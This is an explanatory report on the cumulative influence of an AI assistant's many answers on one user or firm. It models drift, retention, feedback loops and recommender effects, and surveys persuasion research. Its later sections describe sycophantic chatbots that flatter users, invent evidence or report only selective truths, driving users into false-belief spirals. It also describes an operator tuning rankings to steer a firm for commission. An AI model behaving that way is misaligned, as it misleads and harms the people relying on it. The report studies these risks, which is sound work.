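# How an AI system's many small answers add up to influence over one user or organisation

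## Answering questions as a form of influence

Cumulative influence is the combined effect of many answers from one AI system on a single user or organisation. It became a practical matter once people began asking the same assistant questions day after day, about both their work and their personal lives. Even if each answer is accurate, harmless and exactly what the user asked for, the answers together might change the course of a life or a business. Effects too small to notice in one answer might add up over thousands of answers, or they might cancel out.

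In one imagined case, a woman asks an assistant ten questions a day, such as what to cook, how to word an email, whether a rash needs a doctor, or which evening class would suit someone on shifts. After 1,000 days, or about two years and nine months, she has received 10,000 answers. In another, an assistant recommends suppliers to the purchasing desk of a mid-sized manufacturer for routine orders of packaging, screws and cleaning materials. At forty recommendations a week, the desk receives about 2,000 a year, and nobody on the board sees any of them.

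### Systems that only answer

The question of whether answers are a form of influence comes out of an older argument about AI safety. Some researchers have proposed building systems that only supply information and leave people to act on it, as a safer alternative to agents that send emails, place orders or run code themselves.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for "tool AI" in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to follow it, change the settings or ignore it. In Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would do best on some measure. An agent then takes that action, while a tool shows the user the calculation, including the likely consequences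 and the other options that scored well. He granted that a tool might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect trickery or manipulation, since nothing in it aims at a result in the world.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a more exacting version, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One component, the world model, generates causal theories to explain a body of observations. A second, the inference machine, takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the probability that the answer is right. In the ideal case, training leaves only one correct probability for each query, so the system cannot choose an answer for its effects. Each query also goes to a "fresh instance" with no memory of earlier queries. Bengio and colleagues concede that answers still change the world, because users act on them,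 and that a forecast can help bring about what it predicts. To address this, they suggest posing the question about a hypothetical world in which the output has no influence, and having a second instance judge whether showing the answer to people could do harm.

In both proposals, an answer affects the world only through a person, and both rely on that person's judgement. This is reasonable for a single answer, since the woman can read a suggestion about evening classes, think it over and drop it. It is less reasonable for ten thousand answers. She can't weigh ten a day with much care, and by the second or third year some of what she would judge them by came from the assistant. The second-instance check would not obviously help, since it covers the consequences of only one answer at a time.

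*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that people who rely on GPS devices to navigate can lose some of their own skill at it. This can happen even if none of the routes is wrong or manipulative.

Critics of tool AI raised related worries early on. One reader commenting on Karnofsky's post *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* thought driving directions were probably fine, but that people who followed large, complicated plans without understanding them could end up almost anywhere. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* listed, among other hazards, that a system's responses might manipulate users into asking easier questions. Bengio and colleagues explain how one could turn their system into an agent by feeding its outputs and new observations into the next query. A person who takes advice, acts on it and returns the next day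 to report what happened does much the same by hand. The goals in that loop may well be her own, so the resemblance doesn't prove danger. But it does mean that we can't assume a long series of queries is safe just because a single query is.

Today's assistants also don't fully match either design. They usually give one fluent answer rather than a table of scored options. Bengio and colleagues add that training language models to follow instructions and earn human approval typically makes them goal-directed. Many assistants now also take actions. The reassurance that Karnofsky and Bengio's group offer about a system that only answers questions therefore applies only partly to today's assistants.

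### Influence against a baseline

Influence here means the difference between what a user believes, chooses or does with the system's answers and what the same user would have believed, chosen or done under a stated baseline. The baseline is the alternative against which one measures. For a choice between two options the definition comes down to a subtraction:

influence = (chance of the choice with the assistant) − (chance of the choice under the baseline)

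The influence of the same set of answers depends on what the assistant is compared with. Suppose a school-leaver is deciding between nursing and law. Over one spring he asks an assistant a few hundred questions about entry grades, night shifts, debt and what people earn at thirty, and by the end there is an 80% chance that he will enrol in nursing. With no adviser, he would probably have followed his sister into law, and the chance of nursing would have been 20%, so the assistant's influence is 60 percentage points. A search engine would have taken him to most of the same facts, more slowly, and left him at 70%, so compared with a search engine the influence is 10 points. A rival assistant would have told him much the same things and left him at 80%, so compared with the rival the influence is zero.

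The right baseline depends on what someone wants to know. His parents, who wonder what happened to the law degree, have the first in mind. A developer who wants to know how its own design choices affected him should compare its assistant with another that answers the same questions. But if every assistant on the market leans towards nursing, this comparison will show no influence.

Over years the baseline becomes harder to pin down, because in the alternative life the user would have asked different questions as well as received different answers. Had the school-leaver gone into law, he would never have asked about hospital placements. The comparison is then between two trajectories, only one of which happens. A trajectory is the sequence of a user's or organisation's beliefs, choices and circumstances over a long period of use. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026),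 a study of conversations with the company's assistant, found that 22% of people mentioned having sought support elsewhere, from family, friends, professionals or digital sources. It could not determine from transcripts whether Claude had changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead. Logs alone can't supply the missing trajectory, so estimating it takes experiments or reference systems.

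### Influence, benefit, harm and steering

"Influence" is a neutral term. Suppose the assistant at the purchasing desk recommends a cheaper packaging supplier two hundred kilometres away, and the firm switches, which it would not have done if it had phoned round as it used to. The assistant has influenced the firm. If packaging costs fall, the firm benefits. If the old local supplier closes and a strike at the new one then stops the production line, the same recommendation has also harmed the firm, perhaps in the same year.

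Steering is about why the recommendation came out as it did. It is influence that moves a user towards an outcome because the system, its training or its operator favours that outcome. If the assistant's operator earns a commission from the distant supplier and has tuned the rankings to suit, the operator is steering the firm, even where that supplier also happens to be the cheapest. If the assistant ranks suppliers on price because the firm asked it to, the same amount of money may move with no steering at all. (Accurate answers to questions the user chose make the line much harder to draw.)

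Influence, steering and harm are easy to confuse. Evidence that an AI system's answers change a user's behaviour does not show that they harm the user. A good teacher, for example, has great influence over students, and few parents would want less of it. A user's satisfaction is also poor evidence that the system did not steer them.

### Low-stakes answers and long histories

An answer is low-stakes if the consequences would be minor and easy for the user to undo, even if the answer were wrong or the user accepted it without thinking. Help with wording an email is usually low-stakes, unlike the conversations Anthropic's researchers found about medication doses, infant care, immigration and credit card debt. Users may not be more cautious when the stakes are higher. Anthropic cites a study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which found that people were very likely to follow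 AI guidance in both low-stakes and high-stakes cases.

An answer can be low-stakes even when the history of answers it belongs to is not. A purchasing desk can cancel any one order by Friday, but it can't undo two years of orders if its old supplier has since sold the machine that cut its boxes. Mitchell and colleagues draw a similar distinction for individual users. They call an uninterrupted period of conversation a session, and argue that a trend in worrying remarks about depression across many sessions gives a fuller picture of the risk than one such remark in a single session. They also argue that research on manipulative chatbots has concentrated on what is visible within a session, and that persuasion spread over many sessions is harder to detect. They use these two scenarios to illustrate the need for better measurement, and don't estimate how often low-stakes answers add up to something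 serious. Sometimes they may not, as when a person asks for a thousand recipes and the answers affect only what they have for dinner.

### How often people ask, and about what

ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by DoNews in December 2026 (*ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*). Figures on how much each person asks are older. In mid-2025, over 700 million weekly users were sending more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University summary of a large usage study. That is about 3.6 messages a day for each weekly user. A single question can take several messages, so the woman with her ten questions is well above average. At the average rate, a user would take between seven and eight years to send 10,000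 messages.

Six months after signing up, users send 50% more messages a day than at the start and have tried twice as many distinct tasks, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026).

Much of what people ask for is some kind of advice. According to the UNU summary of *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues), practical guidance made up 29% of ChatGPT messages in June 2025, and information-seeking and writing made up 24% each. *How People Use ChatGPT* concluded that the product's economic value comes through decision support. The same three uses still led in August 2026, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), and outside work the largest category was "asking", which OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) defines as seeking information or clarification. In "doing", by contrast, the user wants a finished piece of work or a completed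 task.

What people use ChatGPT for varies a good deal by place and by sample. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), an analysis of WildChat logs, practical guidance made up 14.7% of conversations, compared with 28.8% in OpenAI's global data. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, personal matters made up 55% to 64% of conversations, and health and wellness was prominent in all four countries.

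"Practical guidance" is a broad category that includes tutoring, which alone accounts for roughly a tenth of messages. Anthropic's researchers counted more narrowly, including only conversations in which people asked what they themselves should do in their personal lives. These made up about 6% of Claude conversations, some 38,000 out of 639,000 from different users. Of these, 27% were about health, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance. If the woman's questions followed the same pattern, she would be asking what to do in her personal life in about 600 of her 10,000 questions, and the rest would look like routine tasks.

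Public data contain far less about the purchasing desk. The usage figures above cover accounts that individuals manage. More than two million businesses use OpenAI's models, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses*, but that count does not show how many of them follow routine recommendations every week.

### What an assistant remembers

The language model inside an assistant does not normally change between questions. It works from the text it is given, which within a session includes the conversation so far. Memory across sessions comes from ordinary software around the model, which may save short notes about the user ("works shifts", "is thinking of leaving her job") or search old conversations for passages that seem relevant. When the user asks something new, the software adds these notes or passages to the text the model reads before answering.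 Products differ in how much they store and in how far users can inspect or delete what is stored, or turn memory off.

Suppose the woman complains about her manager in March. In June she asks which evening class to take. Because the assistant has a note of the complaint, it suggests bookkeeping, which could lead to another job, when it might otherwise have suggested pottery. The suggestion is considerate, and she may be glad of it, but nobody could fully explain it from the June question alone. Mitchell and colleagues include the ability to remember users, personalisation and users' tendency to treat chatbots as human among the properties that make long-term risks larger than they were with earlier technologies.

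Bengio and colleagues' fresh instance would remove the stored note, but the woman's earlier conversations could still affect the system through the wording of her question. If she still wanted to leave her job in June, she would probably mention it when she asked about classes.

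## How small effects add up, cancel out or fade

The simplest case to analyse is an assistant that does not adapt to its user, so that each answer has the same average effect however much she has changed. A one-line model describes it:

x(t+1) = r·x(t) + m + noise

Here t is the number of answers, and x(t) is how far the user is from her baseline after t answers. For the woman who asks ten questions a day, x could be how much more she favours leaving her job than she would have without the assistant, in points on a 100-point scale. Each answer pushes x by m on average. The rest of its effect is noise, which varies from answer to answer, is equally likely to go in either direction, and has a typical size (standard deviation) of s. Retention, r, is the share of the existing effect that remains at the next answer. If r is 1, nothing fades, and if r is 0.9, a tenth of the effect fades before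 her next question.

### Drift, noise and retention

Suppose each answer pushes the user by m = 0.01 points on average, and the random part of its effect has a spread of s = 0.1 points, ten times as large. If nothing fades, the average pushes add up to a drift of m × n after n answers. The random parts partly cancel, because some push her one way and some the other, so their spread grows only as s × √n. The drift and the spread are equal when n = (s/m)², which is 100 answers, or ten days of use. After 1,000 answers, the drift is 10 points and the spread is about 3.2.

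If effects fade, the drift levels off. Each answer adds m, but a share (1 − r) of the existing total disappears, so the gain and loss balance at a total of m/(1 − r). With m at 0.01, that total is 1 point when r is 0.99 and 0.1 points when r is 0.9.

| Retention per answer (r) | Drift after 1,000 answers | Spread of the noise | Answers until half of a push has faded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.2 | never |
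| 0.99 | 1 | 0.7 | 69 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 7 |

Lowering retention from 1 to 0.99 cuts the drift after 1,000 answers by nine-tenths, whereas halving every push would cut it by only half. The direction and persistence of the effects therefore matter more than their size. Tiny effects can move someone a long way if they last and point in the same direction, while large effects in random directions produce no drift. For these values of m and s, the drift exceeds the noise in the long run only if r is above about 0.98. With r at 0.9, it stays smaller than the noise however many questions she asks.

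Full retention can't hold indefinitely for an opinion, because after 10,000 answers the drift would be 100 points, the whole length of the scale. Full retention is more realistic for money. If x is the total that the purchasing desk has spent with a distant supplier, every paid invoice stays in the total, so a slight lean in 2,000 recommendations a year adds up in full.

### Whether everyday influences cancel

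One objection to this worry is that people already live among thousands of small influences, such as headlines, adverts and colleagues' remarks, and that these mostly cancel out. In the model, this would mean that m is close to zero, or that r is low enough for little to build up. This is often plausible. A recipe on Monday and a reworded email on Tuesday probably don't push the woman in the same direction about her job.

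The objection is weaker when the pushes have a common source. All 10,000 answers come from one assistant, or from successive versions of it. If its training has left it slightly more likely to favour change over staying put, that bias will be present whenever she asks about work, and asking more questions won't average it out. Her friends' biases differ, so they are more likely to offset one another.

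Friends and newspapers reduce the assistant's influence only if they react to it. Otherwise, their effect is also present in the baseline and cancels out in the subtraction. The user's sister, for example, might argue harder for staying the more the user talks of leaving. In the model, this lowers r, because the pull back grows with the distance the user has moved. Someone who talks her plans over with other people may therefore have lower retention than someone who mostly consults the assistant.

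Noise also cancels less well if the pushes are not independent. Suppose a stored note about her manager affects twenty answers in a row, so that all twenty push her the same way, and the next note affects the twenty after that. With full retention, the spread of the noise after 1,000 answers would then be about 14 points, which is more than the drift. Noise of that size could take her far from where she would otherwise have been, though it would not be steering, because no outcome is favoured.

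### Decisions that outlast the push

The model tracks a leaning that can rise and fall, but many important choices are all-or-nothing and hard to undo. If a temporary influence tips the woman into resigning on Thursday, she may not be able to get her job back, even if that influence has faded by the weekend.

When r is 0.9, the drift is only 0.1 points and half of any push is gone within a day. Suppose she thinks about resigning once a month, and resigns if the assistant's answers have moved her at least 0.5 points towards leaving at that moment. The baseline is a reference system whose answers are just as noisy but have no average push. If the noise follows a bell curve, her chance of resigning each time she thinks about it is about 4.1% with the assistant and 1.5% with the reference system. Over 33 months, her chance of resigning at some point is 75% with the assistant and 39% with the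 reference system. The assistant's influence on whether she resigns is then 36 percentage points, although its influence on her opinion never became noticeable.

These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on where the threshold is. If she would resign only after moving 1 point, the chance of her resigning would stay below 0.2% with either system. Small effects that fade can matter a great deal, but mainly to someone who is already close to a decision.

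A real experiment offers a modest parallel. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, gave participants a £1 bonus and, after a conversation, let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI system told to encourage giving donated about 21 pence more on average than those who had chatted about something unrelated. About four and a half months later, the researchers detected no effect on a new decision about donating, but the charity still had the money from the first. The sums were too small to have lasting consequences for the donors.

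A shift in average opinion can also look larger or smaller when people have to choose yes or no. In a field experiment reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found that a shift of 0.36 standard deviations (a unit based on how much people differ from one another) corresponded to a 21-point change in support for a policy.

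### How quickly persuasion by chatbots fades

Much of the evidence on retention comes from experiments in which researchers instruct a chatbot to change people's minds and then question the same people again later. One such conversation is a far bigger push than a routine answer, so these experiments provide little evidence about m for everyday use, but more about r.

The first large trials followed people for a month or two. In 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* that between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, remained after one month. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, which covered elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, reported that roughly a third remained after more than a month. The immediate effects in the American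 presidential race were small. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, supporters of Kamala Harris moved almost four points on a 100-point scale towards Donald Trump after talking to a pro-Trump chatbot, and Trump supporters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris.

The 2026 study that included the donation experiment has a much longer follow-up. In its tests on political opinions, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 people again after five to ten months (median ten). The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14% of its original size. The effect of human persuaders, who included champion debaters and professional canvassers, had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

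A single constant r does not fit both the one-month and the ten-month results. If 40% of an effect survived each month, only about 0.01% would be left after ten months, but the ten-month study found 14%. The experiments used different AI systems and issues, so the two figures do not track the same effect over time. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that part of the effect fades within weeks and the rest much more slowly.

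Over several years, the part of the effect that fades slowly would matter most. If 14% of every 0.01-point push never faded, that part would add up to 14 points over 10,000 answers. This assumption is generous, because the remaining 1.9 points were measured after only ten months, and the statistical uncertainty around them runs from 0.4 to 3.3. The calculation also assumes that the small effects of ordinary answers fade in the same way as the large effects of deliberate persuasion, which these trials did not test.

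The results vary more over shorter periods. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, about three-fifths of the effect of one early exercise remained after three weeks. Two other studies found no fading over two weeks. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) followed 400 people, some of whom had an AI conversation meant to make them more aware of the limits of their knowledge. Their gain on a questionnaire was practically the same 14 days later (a retention of 1.02).

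Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then argued for a stricter view if the rating was low and a more lenient view if it was high. Where it argued for strictness, the average rating on a nine-point scale rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and two weeks later it was 4.7. Teng and colleagues describe the effect as strengthening, but the further rise was not statistically significant. Extreme ratings also tend to move towards the middle when people repeat them, which could produce a similar change without any persuasion. Teng and colleagues report checks that rule this out, but only 47 people returned for the follow-up, so the result needs repeating on a larger scale.

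*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026), a study in three countries, found no significant positive effect one week after people had used a chatbot. An apparent lasting effect in the American sample came entirely from participants having seen the same claims before. Seeing a claim twice can change how people judge it, regardless of what a chatbot tells them in between.

### What repetition does to a message

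The model also assumes that the thousandth push is as strong as the first, but when persuasion is as strong as it was in the trials, later conversations on the same subject must add less than the first. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people by about 9 points on a 100-point scale. If 40% of that effect survived each month, the total effect of one such conversation a month would level off at 15 points, which is believable. With one a day, it would level off at about 300 points, three times the length of the scale.

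In 1979 the psychologists John Cacioppo and Richard Petty published an experiment in which 193 students listened to an argument for more university funding one, three or five times. Agreement rose with moderate repetition and then fell. Cacioppo and Petty also asked the students to list their thoughts. *What Happens When Messages Are Repeated?*, a summary of the experiment, explains that a few hearings gave students time to see the merits of the argument, but after more they became bored or felt pressured, and began to think of objections. Resistance to this kind of pressure is called reactance, and it occurs when people feel that someone is trying to limit their freedom to decide. Claypool and colleagues (2004) describe later experiments by Garcia-Marques and Mackie that complicated this account, in which people examined repeated messages less closely than new ones.

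The clearest evidence that repetition strengthens belief is the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people obscure but accurate trivia up to 27 times and, a week later, asked them to rate how true each statement was on a scale from 1 to 6. New statements averaged 3.64, those seen once 4.26, those seen nine times 4.78, and those seen 27 times 4.87. The first showing therefore raised the average rating about as much as the next 26 combined, and the gains after the ninth were not statistically significant.

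*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies and put the average effect of repetition on perceived truth at 0.37 SD, after correcting for publication bias. The effect was no weaker when only the gist of a statement was repeated. This matters for assistants, which seldom use exactly the same words twice, although only 16 of the 366 results concerned gist. The effect was also about as large for true statements as for false ones, so accuracy does not prevent it. It was only 0.10 SD among people who had judged whether a statement was true when they first saw it, compared with 0.47 SD among those who had simply read or heard it. Someone who skims ten answers a day is probably closer to the second group. On average, the effect reversed when something indicated at first exposure that a statement was false.

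Repetition works less well when people recognise it as persuasion. Hassan and Barber describe a study by Koch and Zerback, who placed a claim about microcredit in a newspaper interview up to seven times. Repetition made the claim more believable, but it also made readers suspect an attempt to persuade them, which reduced their belief. In *How repeated exposure to persuasive messaging shapes message responses over time* (2024), people who received daily messages for nearly two weeks showed more reactance than a control group but did not differ from it in attitudes. Their anger was the only reaction that grew with each exposure. The effect of repetition also depends on people's existing attitudes. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes research on climate messages in which repetition increased support among people who trusted scientific authority and reduced it among people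 who distrusted it.

Reactance seems less likely with an assistant, because the user asked for the answer and the assistant may word its slant differently each time. Diminishing returns are harder to avoid, even when the assistant keeps offering new facts. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, an AI system made about 37 factual claims per conversation and moved people by roughly 14 points. A version limited to human typing speed and message length made only about 12 claims, a third as many, but still moved people by roughly 10 points.

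All of this evidence concerns belief in a single statement or opinion on a single issue. A purchasing desk makes a separate decision each time it buys something, such as screws one week and cartons the next. Its staff may find the two-thousandth recommendation no more convincing than the tenth, but each one they follow results in another order.

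## Feedback between one user and one system

So far this report has assumed that each answer has the same average effect, whatever came before it. But many assistants and recommendation services use what a person chose or said last time to decide what to offer next. This can create a feedback loop, in which answers change the user, the user then asks different questions, and the system adapts to those questions. The loop can move a person or firm far from the baseline even if the system starts with no leaning.

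### Early accidents in a Pólya urn

The simplest loop of this kind comes from a thought experiment named after the mathematician George Pólya. An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it to the urn along with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. Each red draw makes the next draw more likely to be red.

Suppose the purchasing desk has two equally good packaging suppliers, one in the north and one in the south, and has bought from each once. The assistant recommends each supplier with a probability equal to its share of past orders, and the desk always follows the recommendation. If the next order goes north, the one after that has a two-thirds probability of going north. After five northern orders in a row, the probability that the next order also goes north is six-sevenths.

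The northern supplier's share eventually settles, but chance determines where. At the start, every long-run share from 0% to 100% is equally likely, so there is a one in five chance that one supplier will end up with more than 90% of the business. Early orders matter most. The supplier that wins the first recommendation has a 75% chance of ending up with more than half of all orders, while the thousandth order changes the shares by only about a twentieth of a percentage point. If the desk had tossed a coin each time, later orders would have diluted any early imbalance, and the split after 2,000 orders would almost certainly lie between 47% and 53%.

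This is not steering, because nobody intends the result and the assistant favours neither supplier. It would also be hard to detect. Across a thousand firms using the same assistant, the average northern share would be 50%, as with the coin, even though many of the firms had come to depend on one supplier.

A longer history makes the loop much weaker. If the desk starts with fifty past orders from each supplier, each supplier's long-run share will fall between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. The loop is stronger if the assistant always recommends whichever supplier has had more orders, because the first order after an even start then determines every later recommendation.

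### Recommenders that change what they measure

Services that recommend videos, music or products learn from clicks, and researchers were modelling the resulting feedback loops before chatbots became common. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) describes a user by her level of interest in each item. In a simple version of the model, her interest rises by a small, fixed step when she clicks on an item and falls by the same step when she ignores it. She clicks half the time when her interest is zero, so her interest tends to grow if it is above zero and shrink if it is below. If the step is 0.01 and her interest starts at 1, her chance of clicking is 73% the first time she sees the item and typically about 91% after 200 showings.

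Jiang and colleagues call a user's interests degenerate if they move arbitrarily far from where they began. They proved that, under mild conditions, a user's interest in any item degenerates if the service keeps showing it forever, so the recommender affects only how fast this happens. In their simulations, recommenders that knew the user's interests exactly were among the fastest to cause degeneration, and one that chose at random was the slowest. Adding some randomness usually slowed the process, but it could also speed it up by uncovering the items that reinforced themselves most. They propose continually adding new items so that no single item has to appear endlessly.

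This model assumes that people's interests do not fade, that interest in one item does not affect interest in another, and that nothing outside the service pulls them back. Evidence from real services is mixed. Jiang and colleagues cite a study of MovieLens, a film-recommendation site, that found the films recommended and the films people chose became less varied over time. They also cite a study of Facebook that found people's own choices contributed more to echo chambers than the algorithm did, and several studies of online news that found evidence against such effects.

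A recommender can also correctly predict a preference that it helped to create. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyses a system that treats preferences as fixed while its recommendations change them. Under certain conditions the system still learns the preferences correctly, and systems that rely more heavily on what worked before can polarise them. The purchasing assistant might therefore predict the desk's next choice perfectly only because the desk has learned to choose what the assistant recommends.

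### Fixed and varied recommendations

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, represent a user's preferences as an arrow, p, whose direction shows which features she likes. Each item is also an arrow, q, and both have length 1. Her liking for the item is the product p·q, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. After each recommendation her preferences change according to this rule:

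new p = p + η(p·q)q, rescaled to length 1

The number η sets how impressionable she is. Her preferences turn towards the item if she likes it and away from it if she dislikes it, which psychologists call biased assimilation.

Suppose her liking for bookkeeping courses is 0.5 and η is 0.1. If an assistant suggests bookkeeping every time she asks about evening classes, her liking rises to 0.83 after ten suggestions and 0.97 after twenty. If she had started with a mild dislike, the same suggestions would have pushed her towards the opposite of bookkeeping. A recommender can therefore earn high ratings with very little skill, by finding something she mildly likes and repeating it until she likes it a lot. Even a recommender that always chose the item closest to her tastes would change them, unless the match was perfect.

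Varied recommendations can do better. If two items lie 30 degrees on either side of her preferences, and the system picks between them at random, their pulls balance and her preferences stay roughly where they were. Dean and Morgenstern worked out how to choose such mixtures in general. Their guarantee requires a rich enough choice of items, a good estimate of what she liked at the start, and a user who becomes less impressionable with time. Jiang and colleagues were less hopeful about variety because in their model each item acts on a separate interest, so opposing pulls cannot offset each other. Another approach is to penalise a system for changing preferences.

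The arrow model has no force that returns people to their original tastes. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) adds such a force and lets users decide whether to look at what the system recommends. Opinions run from −1 to 1. If the user reads a recommended article, her new opinion is a weighted average of her original opinion, her latest opinion and the article's position. If she skips it, the article drops out of the average and she moves back towards her original opinion.

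In the main example, the original opinion has a weight of 0.25, the latest opinion 0.2 and the article 0.55. A user who starts at −1 and reads every article arguing for +1 ends up at about 0.38, on the other side of the issue. A second user gets the articles in blocks of eight. If her opinion at the end of a block is more than 0.1 from her original opinion, she reads three fewer articles in the next block. She soon settles on reading two articles in every eight, and her opinion at the end of each block is about −0.99.

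This is encouraging, but the second user still reaches about 0.32 right after her two articles. If she had to vote at that moment, rationing would not have protected her. The model also assumes that she remembers her original opinion and can tell how far she has moved, which may be difficult after two years of small changes. Skipping an article is easy, but a user who stops asking an assistant for help has to find the answers somewhere else.

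### A conversation with an agreeable chatbot

Recommender models describe people choosing from a menu. In a conversation, users also state their views, which gives a system something to agree with. Sycophancy is a system's tendency to agree with or validate what the user has said, whatever the evidence. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked whether it could mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. Their user wants to know whether some claim is true, for example that vaccines are safe, and in the model it is. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

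1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her current belief. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 60% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately collects two pieces of evidence, such as the day's headlines. Each has a 3/5 chance of supporting the truth and a 2/5 chance of supporting the false view.
3. The chatbot reports one piece of evidence. Some of the time it is sycophantic and makes whichever claim best supports what she has just said, even if it has to invent one. Otherwise it picks one of the two headlines at random and reports it truthfully.
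4. The user revises her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

The sycophancy rate is the share of rounds in which the chatbot is sycophantic. A 2025 study by Fanous and colleagues put it at 50% to 70% for leading models, which Chandra and colleagues treat as a rough guide. They started the user at even odds and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each rate from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten points. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user ever became at least 99% sure of the false view.

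The user needs few answers to get there. A headline that supports the false view is 1.5 times as likely if that view is true as if it is not (3/5 divided by 2/5), so each one multiplies the odds by 1.5, and each headline on the other side divides them by 1.5. Twelve more confirming than disconfirming answers multiply the odds by about 130, which takes the user from 50% to 99.2%. Eleven would leave her just short, at 98.9%.

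With an impartial chatbot, very few conversations ended in a spiral. The rate was significantly higher at every level of sycophancy tested, even 10%, and reached about half when the chatbot was always sycophantic. In that case no real evidence reaches the user, and the conversation behaves much like the urn. She is equally likely to voice either opinion first, but then has a 74% chance of ending up convinced of the one she voiced. Chandra and colleagues also tested a chatbot that made false claims at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It caused fewer spirals, so invented evidence alone does not explain the result.

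### True facts and informed users

Chandra and colleagues then restricted the chatbot to true statements, but it could still choose which of its two headlines to report. When the user voices the false view, the chance that at least one of the two headlines supports her is 64%, compared with 40% for a headline picked at random. Spirals became rarer but still increased with sycophancy, and even at a sycophancy rate of 10%, they were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. Accurate answers can therefore mislead through the choice of which truths to report, though whether this counts as steering is a further question.

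The table assumes a sycophancy rate of 50% for the two sycophantic chatbots. It also assumes a conversation with no time limit, so the chances are somewhat higher than they would be over 100 rounds.

| Chatbot | Confidence in the false view above which most answers support it | Chance that the user becomes 99% sure of it |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | none | 0.8% |
| Sycophantic, true facts only | 92% | 6% |
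| Sycophantic, may invent claims | 60% | 31% |

The middle column shows a tipping point, like zero interest in the recommender model. One misleading answer is enough to bring an undecided user to the tipping point if the chatbot can invent evidence. If it has to be truthful, she needs six more misleading answers than accurate ones to get there, and will usually learn the truth first.

Warning the user also helps. Chandra and colleagues modelled an informed user who knows how a chatbot chooses sycophantic answers but has to estimate how often it gives them during the conversation. Spirals became much rarer, but at sycophancy rates from 10% to 50% they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, spirals declined because constant agreement is easy to spot and the user stopped trusting the answers. Her belief then stayed close to even odds, which protected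 her from the false view but also kept her from learning much.

Combining the two remedies did not remove the problem either. With a truthful chatbot and an informed user, spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot at sycophancy rates of 20% and higher. The informed user was more vulnerable to the truthful chatbot than to the one that invented claims, probably because selective truths leave fewer signs of sycophancy. Chandra and colleagues mention two real users who kept spiralling even after they came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them. Eugene Torres, an accountant who began by using a chatbot for office tasks, came to believe that the world was false, and Allan Brooks became convinced that he had made a mathematical discovery.

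Chandra and colleagues regard their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. This is only partly convincing, because real people reason less well but are also more stubborn. Someone who gave each answer half its proper weight would need a lead of 23 confirming answers instead of 12. The simulated user also has no friends, newspapers or doctor to consult, and starts with no opinion. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger initial belief in the truth would make spirals less common. Using a later model, Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026) found in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* that sufficiently strong and authentic outside evidence can reverse a false belief that sycophancy has reinforced.

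### Evidence that systems move towards their users

The system's adaptation to the user has the best evidence of any step in the loop. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 266 people each considered one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Some read a fixed statement against their view. Others debated for at least ten minutes with a chatbot, based on GPT-4o, that the researchers had told to take the opposite side. In some of these debates, the chatbot also had personal information about the participant.

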